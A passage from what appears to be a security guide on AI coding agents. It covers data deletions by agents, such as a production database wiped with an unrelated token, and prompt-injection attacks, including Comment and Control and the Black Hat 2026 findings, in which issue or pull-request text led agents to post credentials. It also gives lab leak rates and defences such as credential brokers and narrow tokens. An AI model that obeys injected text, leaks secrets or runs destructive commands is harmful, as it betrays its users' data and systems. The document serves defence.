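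Cyera built its collection of cases from 7,246 public records dated from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, AI-safety research, the security press and community threads. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, and its researchers then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that Cyera calls verified and relevant to businesses, including the 188 without an attacker.

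Sixty-five cases are deletions of data or code, mostly by coding agents. The selection rules are loose. The 188 cases are defined in one place as those that directly harmed an organisation and in another as those that involved production systems. The three categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. The cases also go well beyond coding agents, including stalled robotaxis and an exposed customer-service chatbot.

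Some entries in Cyera's collection are out of date or hard to verify. It describes some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although it was published a month after PocketOS got the data back. Five of its examples come from Claude Code's public bug tracker, where the mistaken report about ten-minute resets also appeared. A product whose users report problems privately would look safer in such a list.

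The larger problem is still that the total number of deletions by agents is unknown, so the share that cause harm can't be calculated. Cyera found 65 destructive deletions worldwide in 33 months, while agents on the Harvard cluster alone ran `rm -f` thousands of times a week. Perhaps nearly all deletions by agents are harmless, or perhaps people rarely publicise the harmful ones, and both explanations may be partly right. Cyera suspects that companies keep many incidents quiet.

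Cyera's list can't show whether the risk is rising or falling. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which it connects with the spread of coding agents in companies. If the number of users grows quickly, accidents can increase even while each agent becomes less likely to cause one.

### Two harmless deletions in production

Incident lists also leave out dangerous actions that happen to turn out well. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off permission prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for the production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of their agents ran `DROP TABLE` in production, a command that deletes a table and everything in it.

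The agents deleted no data that anyone wanted. Both tables were temporary, and the developers had made them shortly before and meant to rebuild them. The reviewers checked the agents' settings, the session records and the database logs, and concluded that the developers had authorised the work. The company didn't class either deletion as an incident, so a collection like Cyera's would not include them.

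Salomon and colleagues, of Bluebear Security, argue that the setup was still a vulnerability. Nothing in it distinguished a temporary table from a critical one, so the safe outcome depended on the agents choosing the right name. They present the case as an illustration, not a measure of how common such setups are, and the underlying records are confidential.

With these two commands, the agents did exactly what the developers wanted, and a permission prompt would have added only a click. But the same access would have allowed a mistaken command. Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production by default, temporary extra rights when a task needs them, and separate authorisation before any command that changes the structure of a production database.

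For temporary tables, a less disruptive option is to give the agent a database account that owns one schema (a named group of tables) for temporary work and nothing else. In PostgreSQL databases, only a table's owner, the owner of its schema, or an administrator can drop the table. The agent can therefore drop any table in its own schema without asking, but the database will block it from dropping the customers' table.

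### Backups and recovery

PocketOS recovered because Railway had a copy that the API call didn't destroy. The developer in the junction case had kept the history in the same folder as the work, and lost both. A backup therefore needs to be somewhere the agent's credentials can't delete it, such as an account that the agent's machine has no login for. Having the backup system fetch the data is safer than having the agent's machine send it, because the machine then needs no password for the backups. Some storage services can also lock a copy so nobody can delete it before a set date.

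Replication isn't a substitute for a backup, because it keeps a second live copy in step with the first and can copy a deletion too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a case that didn't involve AI. Google Cloud deleted the systems of a fund managing $124 billion, and copies in more than one region did not prevent the loss. The fund recovered because it also kept a backup with another company.

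Pushing commits to a remote repository gives code some protection, as long as the agent can't rewrite the history there. A push doesn't include uncommitted changes or files that git ignores, and the ignored files often include local databases and data files.

Teams should also practise restoring their backups. Crane learned only after the deletion that the newest backup he could restore himself was three months old, which a single rehearsal would have revealed. In a useful rehearsal, the team restores the data to a separate machine, then records how long it took and the date of the newest entry. Any work done after that date would be lost in a real deletion.

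Delayed deletion is the quickest remedy when it applies, but 48 hours is short. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, as happened at PocketOS, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, and a company that closes for the weekend may not notice until Monday. Railway's delay also covers only whole volumes and projects, so an agent with the database password can still empty a table immediately.

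Separate production access would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. With it, the shell the agent uses for everyday work has no credential that can change the live system, not even a forgotten one in an old file. Narrower tokens also limit what the agent can change, but only if someone checks what each token can do.

A team can test all of these measures without risking real data:

| Measure | Test |
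|---|---|
| Backups the agent can't delete | Create a dummy backup and try to delete it with every credential on the agent's machine |
| A working restore | Restore the latest backup to a separate machine and compare it with the live data |
| Delayed deletion | Delete a dummy volume through the API, not the dashboard, and then undo it |
| Separate production access | From the agent's shell, try to create an empty table in production, which should fail |

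## Attacks that make an agent send secrets out

Nobody was trying to cause harm in those deletions. An attacker can exploit the same access by getting an agent to fetch a secret and send it somewhere. Theft through an agent depends on three conditions:

- The agent reads text that an attacker can write.
- The agent can reach a secret.
- The agent has a way to send data out.

This kind of theft requires three conditions, and removing any one of them stops it. For example, a stranger's bug report may tell AI assistants to post the contents of `.env` as a comment. The attack fails if the agent never reads strangers' bug reports, if it can't reach the key in that file, or if it can't post comments or otherwise contact the outside world. Microsoft recommends checking for these conditions under the name "Agents Rule of Two". Its version of the last condition also covers making changes, because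 an attacker who can't get a secret out may still get the agent to plant malicious code.

Each condition is broader than it looks. Text that an attacker can write includes pull request titles, project settings, the code in a package and parts of a web page that the browser doesn't display. The downloads on the Harvard cluster suggest that most agents meet this condition. The secrets include the harness's own key for the model provider, which many unattended agents need to run. A way out is anywhere the attacker can later look, such as a public comment, a commit or a build log.

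A browser built into a coding tool can meet all three conditions by itself. It reads pages that anyone can write, and it can send data out by opening a URL that contains the data. If the user has logged in to websites in that browser, it also holds session cookies, which give anyone who has them access to the user's accounts.

### Project settings that run commands

Some attacks work without fooling the model. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that researchers at the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. In each, the harness acted on settings from a repository, so someone who had only downloaded the code and started Claude Code could lose control of their machine or API key.

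One flaw involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Teams share hooks in `.claude/settings.json`, a file that comes with the project's code. When a user opened a new folder, Claude Code asked whether they trusted it and mentioned running files "with your permission". A user who agreed could reasonably expect to be asked again before each command, but the hooks ran immediately. Anthropic finished fixing this on 26 August 2025 by making the warning clearer.

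Another flaw involved MCP servers, which the harness starts by running commands listed in the project. The project's settings could approve those servers in advance, so the commands ran before the user had answered the trust question. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 22 September 2025.

The remaining flaw involved `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which sets the address where Claude Code sends its requests. Each request includes the user's API key. A repository could set the address to an attacker's server, and Claude Code would send requests there before the user had answered the trust question. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could also give access to files that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. Since 28 December 2025, Claude Code has made no requests until the user answers.

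Researchers demonstrated these attacks and report no thefts by others. Even with the fixes, a trusted folder's hooks can run commands, so users still have to decide whether to trust a folder. Anyone opening an unfamiliar repository should first read its `.claude/` folder and `.mcp.json`, as they would an installation script.

### Agents that read strangers' contributions

On a CI runner, an attack can succeed with no user present. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, can start an agent whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request. This setup meets all three conditions by design, because the agent reads what a stranger wrote, often with the project's secrets in the same environment, and posts a reply that the stranger can read.

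In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents of this kind under the name "Comment and Control". Guan's account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), explains what went wrong in each:

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put the pull request's title straight into the model's prompt and didn't limit the agent's tools. The agent posted the project's credentials as a "security finding".
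- Google's Gemini CLI Action included issue comments in the prompt, and the agent posted its own API key in public.
- GitHub's Copilot agent read a part of the issue that the web page doesn't display. A maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot, but saw only a harmless request.

Copilot had three extra protections, and each had a gap. A filter removed secrets from the shell's environment but left them in the processes that had started the shell. A secret scanner detected keys only in their usual format. A firewall limited network access but allowed connections to GitHub, where the attacker could collect the data.

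By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the repository. Guan points out that some projects override this. Jobs triggered by a new issue or comment don't have the same protection.

The vendors' fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid a $100 reward. Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat* dates Anthropic's fix, which blocked one command, to 25 November 2025. Google paid $1,337. Guan told the reporter for SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that Google had added warnings to the model's instructions but left the agent with the same tools. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of its design. Black & White Path lists a fix for Copilot, but in the reply that Guan quotes, GitHub says only that it is exploring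 further restrictions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the companies published an advisory, so people who relied on security notices would not have heard about the flaws.

Microsoft found a flaw in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose agent for GitHub Actions. The agent's shell could run without the secrets in its environment, but its file-reading tool had no such protection and could read the API key from the running process. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.128 on 5 May.

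*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a faulty check that was supposed to let only people who could already change the code start the agent. It also let in any GitHub App, an automated account that anyone can create. Anthropic fixed this on 16 January 2026, four days after it was reported. One of Anthropic's example workflows also let anyone start the agent, and many projects had copied it. Fixing the related problems took until April. RyotaK showed that an attacker could have changed the code of Claude Code Action itself and, through that, every project that used it.

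### The August 2026 findings

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated attacks on the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on their own repositories. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) notes that the agents ran with default settings, so the vendors couldn't blame a customer's configuration. In all three agents, one part of the harness labelled something as safe, and a later part relied on that label to take a more powerful action.

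| Agent | Cause | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The check on commands treated an option as harmless text, but Git ran it as a program | Several patches, each followed by a new finding |
| Gemini CLI | Commands started without secrets but could read those of the parent process | A rating of 10 out of 10 and a redesign of how unattended runs decide what to trust |
| Codex | One pass could write to the instruction file `AGENTS.md`, which a more privileged pass then obeyed | Separate, isolated jobs |

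All three vendors had released fixes by 6 August. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, warns that organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed. OpenAI, for instance, repaired its own workflow, but that repair does not protect customers who built similar ones.

The Codex case shows why checking each job separately isn't enough. The pass that read strangers' text had few privileges, and the privileged pass didn't read that text directly, but both used the same folder. RyotaK found a similar chain on GitHub, where an attacker could use the token from a job with few privileges to edit an issue that a more privileged job would later read.

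In the Claude Code case, Meged still got secrets out after Anthropic had removed the agent's shell access, eventually through the public download counters on Hugging Face. Downloading a file changes a counter that anyone can see, so even an action that only reads data can leak secrets.

### The thefts at Nx and Cline

Criminals have used agents too. Nx is a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, using a publishing token they had stolen through a flaw in the project's GitHub workflow. Installing one of these versions ran a script that collected tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If the script found Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q on the machine, it also started that agent with permission checks off and prompted it to list files likely to contain secrets. The script then uploaded the results to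 a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

npm removed the malicious versions after about five hours, and GitHub disabled the public repositories the next day. Nx's maintainers replaced their tokens and switched to a way of publishing that needs no long-lived token.

The agents made the search more flexible because a model can recognise a promising file without a fixed list of names. But the script was already running under the user's account, so it could have searched for files and uploaded them without an agent. Restricting the agents would have stopped only their part of the theft. The three conditions describe what an attacker can do through an agent, not what malware already on the machine can do directly.

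An attacker compromised Cline, an open-source coding agent, through an AI workflow. RyotaK dates the attack to 17 February 2026 and says it exploited a misconfiguration similar to the one in Anthropic's example. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, the attacker stole Cline's npm publishing token and released Cline 2.3.0, which contained an unauthorised agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours.

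Microsoft has seen strangers attempt prompt injection in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. In one case, someone appeared to be testing attacks on a copy of a large documentation project. Microsoft reports no theft from these attempts, and nobody has published a count of how many succeed.

### How often attacks succeed in tests

Laboratory tests measure how often these attacks succeed. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in 20 real repositories and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary tasks in them. Across 1,920 runs, they varied the task, the wording of the request, the agent's extra instructions and the placement of the code. They counted an attack as successful if a particular file from the agent's container reached a test server.

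The user's task had the largest effect on how often the file leaked. It leaked in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% when it was to install and build the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Agents setting up a project tended to inspect its configuration, and they warned the user about the malicious code in 34.9% of runs. Agents running tests treated the test files as something to execute, and warned the user in only 9.4% of runs.

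Zhu and colleagues also tried other agents and models, with no extra instructions. Each percentage in this table is based on 144 to 162 runs, and the last column combines them:

| Agent and model | Install and build | Run tests | Fix a bug | Add a feature | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 44.7% | 4.4% | 11.9% | 22.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 41.9% | 10.6% | 15.6% | 23.0% |
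| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 13.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 12.2% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-5.4 leaked the file about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, an open-source harness. So the difference between Codex and Claude Code may come from the harness as much as from the model.

The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Zhu and colleagues rewrote each request in three styles found in developers' real prompts. Over about 480 runs per style, the attack succeeded 25.8% of the time with the plain request, 26.5% with a vague one full of typos, 21.1% with a chatty, vague one and 20.5% with a very short, indirect one. Only the short style differed significantly from the plain one (p = 0.036), which is weak evidence given three comparisons.

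Short requests aren't a defence. In one matched pair of runs, the agent with the short request was safer because it did less work. It made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the tests containing the malicious code. Across the study, agents completed 54.7% of tasks with short requests and 62.3% with plain ones. They both finished the task and kept the file safe in 40.5% of runs with short requests, slightly less than the 42.5% with plain ones.

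Explicit security rules didn't help much either. They raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.5% to 14.8%, but the attack succeeded at about the same rate (22.3% against 22.6%), often because the warning came after the code had run.

The file in these tests was `/etc/passwd`, a standard list of account names that any program on a Linux machine can read. An agent might be more careful with a real key, so the rates could be lower for one. The agents also ran without approval prompts, and Codex's default local sandbox would normally have blocked the upload. A person who ran the same tests by hand would have triggered the same code, so the rates reflect the danger of working in a poisoned repository and don't show how much an agent adds to it.

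### Malicious skill files

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested attacks delivered through a skill. They had six language models describe each of 471 real attack commands as a routine setup step. They then asked two agents, Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3 Flash) and Qwen Code (running Qwen3-Coder-Plus), to build a small web app in a folder containing the skill. Both agents had automatic approval for every action.

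For commands that send data out, Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 67.2% (88 of 131 runs), with 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 38.5% for Qwen Code. A run counted as a success if the agent merely said it would run the command, so these rates measure willingness rather than actual theft. Across all 5,629 runs in the study, the researchers confirmed only once that a command had actually run. They blame the two-minute time limit and the restrictive test environment, and they may be right.

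The 131 runs come from only about 11 different commands, each tried with six descriptions in two agents. The Qwen figure is less certain than the Gemini one because the three small language models that judged the transcripts agreed with each other no better than chance for Qwen Code. However, their majority verdict matched a human reviewer's well in a sample of the disputed runs.

The agents explicitly recognised the attack in 2.0% of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually ignored the setup step or mentioned it without acting on it. Qwen Code sometimes skipped the step because it looked irrelevant to a web app, but an attacker could get around this by writing a step that looks more relevant.

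### What newer models change

Neither study covers the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made no clear difference in Codex. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working attack on Claude Code and Codex with models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the vulnerability wasn't limited to older models. But in the tests with planted secrets described earlier, some of the largest improvements between models were in how they handled untrusted code, so current models may well resist these attacks more often.

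A lower success rate helps less when the attacker can keep trying, as a stranger can by opening issue after issue on a public repository. If each attempt had a 6.6% chance of success, the overall figure for Claude Code above, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give the attacker about a 50% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that resists an attack once will often resist it again, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. A better model would not have prevented Check Point's attacks, because the harness acted before the model did anything.

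### Checking a setup against the three conditions

The check starts with three lists. They should cover every job that shares files, issues or credentials with the agent, since an attack can pass from one job to another.

| Condition | What to list | When it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Text an attacker can write | Issues, pull requests, web pages, packages, skills, project settings, replies from MCP servers | Only trusted people can write any of it |
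| A secret within reach | Environment variables, readable files, the harness's own key, tokens for MCP servers, logged-in browser sessions | Nothing on the list would be useful to a thief |
| A way to send data out | Network access, comments, commits, public logs and summaries | No outsider can see any effect of what the agent does |

For agents on GitHub, this command finds many of the workflows that a stranger may be able to start:

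```
grep -rnE 'allowed_non_write_users|pull_request_target|issue_comment|issues:' .github/workflows/
```

The Claude Code Action setting `allowed_non_write_users` lets people who can't change the code use the action, and RyotaK advises against using it at all. `pull_request_target` can give secrets to a job started by an outsider's pull request. The other two terms match jobs that react to comments and issues, along with some harmless lines about permissions.

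A team can test the last two conditions by putting a dummy secret where the real one would be, then directly telling the agent to read it and send it to a server the team controls. If the dummy arrives, both conditions hold. If the model refuses, the test is inconclusive, because an attacker may find a more persuasive request. The team should then try the same actions by hand with each of the agent's tools. In Microsoft's case, testing only the shell would have missed the file-reading tool.

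If all three conditions hold, the team has to remove one, and the easiest one to remove depends on the agent's job. A developer's own agent usually has to read outside material, so removing its credentials or limiting its network access makes more sense. An agent that sorts incoming bug reports has to read strangers' text and needs a key for the model provider, so the remaining option is to block it from sending secrets out.

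Suppose the shop from the payment example wants an agent to label bug reports. The agent's job can connect only to the model provider, prints nothing to the public log, and passes a single word to a second job that contains no model. The second job checks that the word is one of eight permitted labels and applies it. An attacker who takes complete control of the agent can still choose the label, which reveals at most three bits per report. A random key of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so stealing it would take about 80 bug reports.

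## Reducing the credentials an agent can reach

Keeping secrets out of an agent's reach removes one of the three conditions for theft and prevents accidental misuse. The first step is to list the credentials the agent can reach. A theft provides the best evidence of what such a list will contain.

Shai-Hulud 2, mentioned earlier, was a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that broke out on 24 November 2025. Installing an infected npm package ran a script that copied the machine's environment variables, searched its disk for secrets and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian found 33,185 unique secrets in data from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of them still worked, about one for every two machines, and each working secret was in about eight places. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than a hundred. Because 59% of the machines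 were CI runners, an inventory limited to laptops would have missed most of the affected machines.

The sample includes only developers' machines that installed an infected package, so it isn't random. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) traces over 60% of infections to two packages. The worm also needed a working GitHub token to upload anything, so GitHub tokens are over-represented. When it found none on a machine, it used one from an earlier victim, which GitGuardian says duplicated valid tokens across many uploads. Repeated CI runs may also have uploaded the same data more than once. The figure of eight places is therefore probably too high for a single machine.

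Other flaws make the count of secrets too low. The worm's collector for cloud keys returned almost nothing, the worm did not search agents' memory folders, and many owners seem to have replaced their keys before GitGuardian tested them. The share of CI runners is also uncertain. Wiz classified only 23% of infections as developer machines, while GitGuardian's first analysis identified about 20% of the machines as GitHub runners, which are only one kind of CI runner.

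### Making the inventory

Whoever does the inventory should work from the shell the agent uses, under the same account and inside the same sandbox if there is one. These commands list likely places without printing any secrets:

```
compgen -e      # in bash, names of environment variables
find ~ -type f \( -name '.env*' -o -name '*credentials*' -o -name '.npmrc' \
  -o -name '.pypirc' -o -name '*.pem' -o -name '*.key' -o -name 'id_*' \) 2>/dev/null
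ssh-add -l      # SSH keys that programs can sign with
```

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* also lists `~/.azure/`, `~/.docker/config.json` and `~/.kube/config`. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) covers 14 AI tools and reports that many store their own logins as plain text in predictable places. GitGuardian (2026) found that an August 2026 relative of the worm searched 469 locations, up from 189 in an earlier version, and that the additions included settings for Cursor, Codex and Gemini.

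A cloud machine may also have credentials that aren't in any file. Many cloud providers run a metadata service, at a fixed internal address, which gives the machine's credentials to any program that requests them.

A scanner can also search file contents, but it will produce many false alarms. The worm's scan listed 339,000 distinct strings. GitGuardian filtered that list, searched the environment variables itself, and counted about a tenth as many secrets.

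The next step is to test what each credential can do. Some tools report this directly:

```
gh auth status                 # GitHub account and, for classic tokens, the scopes
aws sts get-caller-identity    # AWS account and role
kubectl auth can-i --list      # permitted actions on a Kubernetes cluster
```

GitGuardian (2026) describes a demonstration attack by Wiz on Amazon Q's extension for VS Code. The extension started MCP servers listed in any project the developer opened, and those servers inherited the developer's live AWS credentials. Wiz used the AWS command to find out whose access it had.

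For other services, someone has to read the token's settings and try a harmless change that should fail. A token's name or purpose doesn't reliably show what it can do. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the company's database with a token made for managing web domains.

The team can then remove any credentials the agent doesn't need for its task, which is often most of them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. If nobody needs a credential, revoking it at the service is safer than deleting the file, because copies may remain elsewhere. If only the developer needs it, the team can move it to an account or machine that the agent can't use.

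### Narrower and shorter-lived replacements

Some tasks need a credential, but the credential can grant more access than the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent connected to GitHub through MCP with a classic personal access token. With full repository scope, the token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools. The extra access can expose private data. In one reported case, a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. With a read-only token for the public repository alone, the agent could not have opened the private ones.

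The main replacements limit different things:

| Replacement | What it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only token | Changes and deletions | The agent can still leak whatever it can read |
| Single-repository token | The number of projects at risk | Anything the token permits in that repository |
| Token that expires within the hour | The time a thief has to use it | Misuse that takes seconds |
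| Separate identity for the agent | Confusion with the user's own actions and rights | Whatever rights the team gives that identity |
| No production access | Damage to the live system | Damage to test systems and any real data copied there |

The same worm provides a rough test of how much expiry helps. Wiz counted up to 400,000 unique strings in the results of the worm's disk scans, and about 10,000 of them (2.5%) had been verified as working. More than half of those 10,000 were short-lived signed tokens, and only 25 of these tokens still worked on 1 December, a week after the main wave. Over 60% of the stolen npm tokens still worked. The two groups differ in more than lifetime, but tokens expire whether or not their owner notices the theft. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* reports that some valuable cloud and CI credentials still worked more than 72 hours after the attack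 became public.

GitHub Apps can use tokens that expire after one hour, and the owner can restrict each token to named repositories and permissions. The app creates these tokens with a longer-lived private key. If that key is on the agent's disk, anyone who steals it can create new tokens indefinitely, so the program that issues the tokens must run somewhere the agent can't reach.

Giving the agent its own identity lets the owner revoke its access without locking out the developer, and lets the service log the agent's actions separately from the developer's. This only helps if the agent can't also use the developer's login.

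Parkinson and colleagues propose charging the agent for access by the minute. The agent starts with very little access and borrows more when it needs it. More powerful access costs more, and the agent has a limited budget. In their simulated example, an agent fixing a broken build first borrows read access, adds write access after finding the fault, and returns both when finished. This costs 93 units and includes six minutes of write access, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240. Nobody has yet tested whether real models respond to such prices, but the budget would limit them even if they didn't.

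### One request through a credential broker

A credential broker lets the agent use a key without holding it. Suppose the shop's agent needs to list recent card payments:

1. The agent runs the usual command, `curl -H "Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENTS_API_KEY" https://api.payments.example/charges`. The variable contains a meaningless placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`.
2. Network settings send the request to the broker, which runs outside the agent's sandbox. The request is encrypted, so the broker answers with its own certificate, which the sandbox trusts because the setup installed it, and decrypts the request.
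3. The broker compares the destination with its rules. One rule assigns the payment key to `api.payments.example`.
4. The broker fetches the real key from a protected store, puts it in the header in place of the placeholder, and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection.
5. The payment company sees an ordinary authenticated request and returns the list of payments, which the broker passes to the agent.

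If an attacker tricks the agent into sending `$PAYMENTS_API_KEY` to another server, that server receives only the placeholder. The real key also stays out of transcripts, logs and the test file where the agent once hardcoded it.

Infisical's *Agent Proxy* describes the same sequence for Stripe. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar broker for AI agents in healthcare, introduced after an audit found keys in shell settings, `.env` files and configuration that any account could read. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a prototype broker that also performs SSH actions itself. The paper includes an evaluation plan but no results yet.

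Docker's *Manage credentials* documents some gaps in a broker that people can use today. The broker adds keys only to HTTPS requests. For custom secrets, it also masks copies of the key in replies, because a service may repeat the key in an error message. However, it can miss a key that the service has split up, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket connections, which stay open for messages in both directions. The broker can also fetch keys by running a program on the developer's machine. That program must be outside any folder the agent can write to, or the agent could replace it and run its own code outside the sandbox.

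### A test of one vault

Kenney and colleagues tested such a design in September 2026, using their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code names a connector, a stored link to one service, and the vault adds the key only to requests to that service's address.

Two experiments ran in the product's sandbox, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector to FRED, an economic data service. Each check had a written definition of a secure result before it ran. Some checks looked for the key in environment variables, 12 common file locations and the headers of a request before it left the program. Others called websites that repeat back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would send the key to the wrong place. The experiments also tried to reach the metadata services of two cloud providers.

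All 16 checks gave the secure result. GitHub accepted a request from code that had no key, the three repeating websites received no key, and OpenAI's service rejected a call because it had no key. The metadata services didn't respond.

The FRED connector did not work, however, because the vault was set to put the key in a header and FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED rejected the request. Nothing leaked, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the vault would withhold the key from other destinations, since the key never reached its proper one. The GitHub experiment is more convincing because its request succeeded, which proves that the vault was adding a key.

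Sixteen hand-picked checks can't give a failure rate. The researchers also didn't test redirects, in which an approved service sends the request on to another address, or an approved service controlled by an attacker. By the researchers' own ratings, on a scale where 25 is worst, the threat from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4 after they added the vault, but the threat from a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

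### The Agent Authenticator proposal

A broker's stored key still works for anyone who steals it from the broker. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes replacing such keys altogether. Ganesan examined five incidents, including Comment and Control, the theft at Nx and the Shai-Hulud worm, and found four recurring failures:

- Any program on the machine can read the secrets, and whoever copies one can use it from anywhere.
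- The safeguards run inside the agent, so text that misleads the agent can also disable them.
- Credentials allow more than the task requires and last longer.
- Services can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, or link an action to the person who authorised it.

The proposal adapts passkeys, which people use instead of passwords. A passkey works only for the website it was made for, and the private key can stay in the device's secure hardware. The browser determines which website is asking, so a fake site can't trick the user into logging in to the real one. A person has to confirm each passkey login, so an agent working alone can't use them.

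In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds a different hardware key for each service. A person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate that states which services and actions the agent may use and until when. When the agent requests an action, the harness, not the model, identifies the connected service to the authenticator. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs. If the mandate marks the action as risky, the person must first approve that exact action, perhaps on their phone. The service verifies the signatures and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

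Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two. Nobody has built the full design, so these are predictions. The prediction for Nx seems optimistic, because malware on a developer's machine also steals the developer's own keys, which would have to be moved off the disk too.

### Using a key without reading it

Hiding a credential from an agent doesn't stop the agent from misusing it. In July 2026, researchers at Noma Labs used a public GitHub issue to ask an agent to fetch material from other repositories in the same organisation. The agent had permission to read them, and it posted a private repository's README in a public comment. The attack stole no credential, so a broker that hid the token would not have prevented it.

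SSH has the same problem. Docker can let programs in a sandbox request signatures made with the developer's SSH keys while the keys stay outside. An agent with that access can't copy a key, but it can log in wherever the key works if network rules allow the connection.

The broker therefore needs rules about actions as well as destinations. The shop's broker could let the agent list payments but not issue refunds. If the agent must issue refunds, the broker would also have to check the amount and recipient. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates four questions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what the request contains and how much data comes back.

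Rules that check each request separately can still miss a dangerous combination. An agent might read a private repository, give up that access, and then post in public while the private code is still in its context, with each step allowed on its own. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the system track what kinds of material a session has handled and block the agent from writing anywhere public for the rest of the session once it has read both untrusted text and private data.

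### Comparing two tokens

In an invented case, a shop has 50 repositories and an agent that summarises bug reports in one of them. The agent's token leaks into a public build log, and the shop notices 30 days later. If the token were permanent and had administrator rights, a thief could use those 30 days to delete or sabotage all 50 repositories, at a cost to the shop of $200,000. If it expired after an hour and could only read one repository, the thief would have at most an hour to copy that repository's contents, at a cost of $4,000.

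If the leak is equally likely at any point in the short-lived token's one-hour lifetime, the token has 30 minutes left on average. A thief who checks the log once a day, at a random time, has a 0.5 / 24 = 2.1% chance of finding the token while it still works.

| | Permanent administrator token | One-hour read-only token |
|---|---|---|
| Time exposed | 720 hours | 0.5 hours on average |
| Possible loss | $200,000 | $4,000 |
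| Expected loss if a thief checks daily | $200,000 | about $83 |
| Expected loss if a thief acts at once | $200,000 | $4,000 |

Expiry reduces the expected loss from the slow thief 48-fold, and narrower permissions reduce it another 50-fold. Only the narrower permissions help against a program that watches the log and acts within seconds. Parkinson and colleagues similarly warn that their budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but not the harm it can do in that time.

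The table also assumes a single leak. If every run prints a fresh token to the log, the slow thief has about a 65% chance of catching at least one over 50 runs. If the one readable repository contains customers' records, copying it could do as much damage as sabotage, so making the token read-only would help much less.

### Cost, broken tools and services without narrow tokens

Someone has to run the broker, install its certificate and write its rules, and the broker becomes a valuable target because it can reach many keys. A single developer can get much of the benefit without one by deleting unused credentials and creating a few read-only tokens. A team with many agents has more to gain from a broker, partly because it makes replacing a key easier. GitGuardian explains that owners often leave leaked keys in place because they are embedded in so many systems that changing one might break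 something. A broker keeps the agents' key in one place, and Infisical says its proxy picks up a new value within a minute, with no need to restart the agents.

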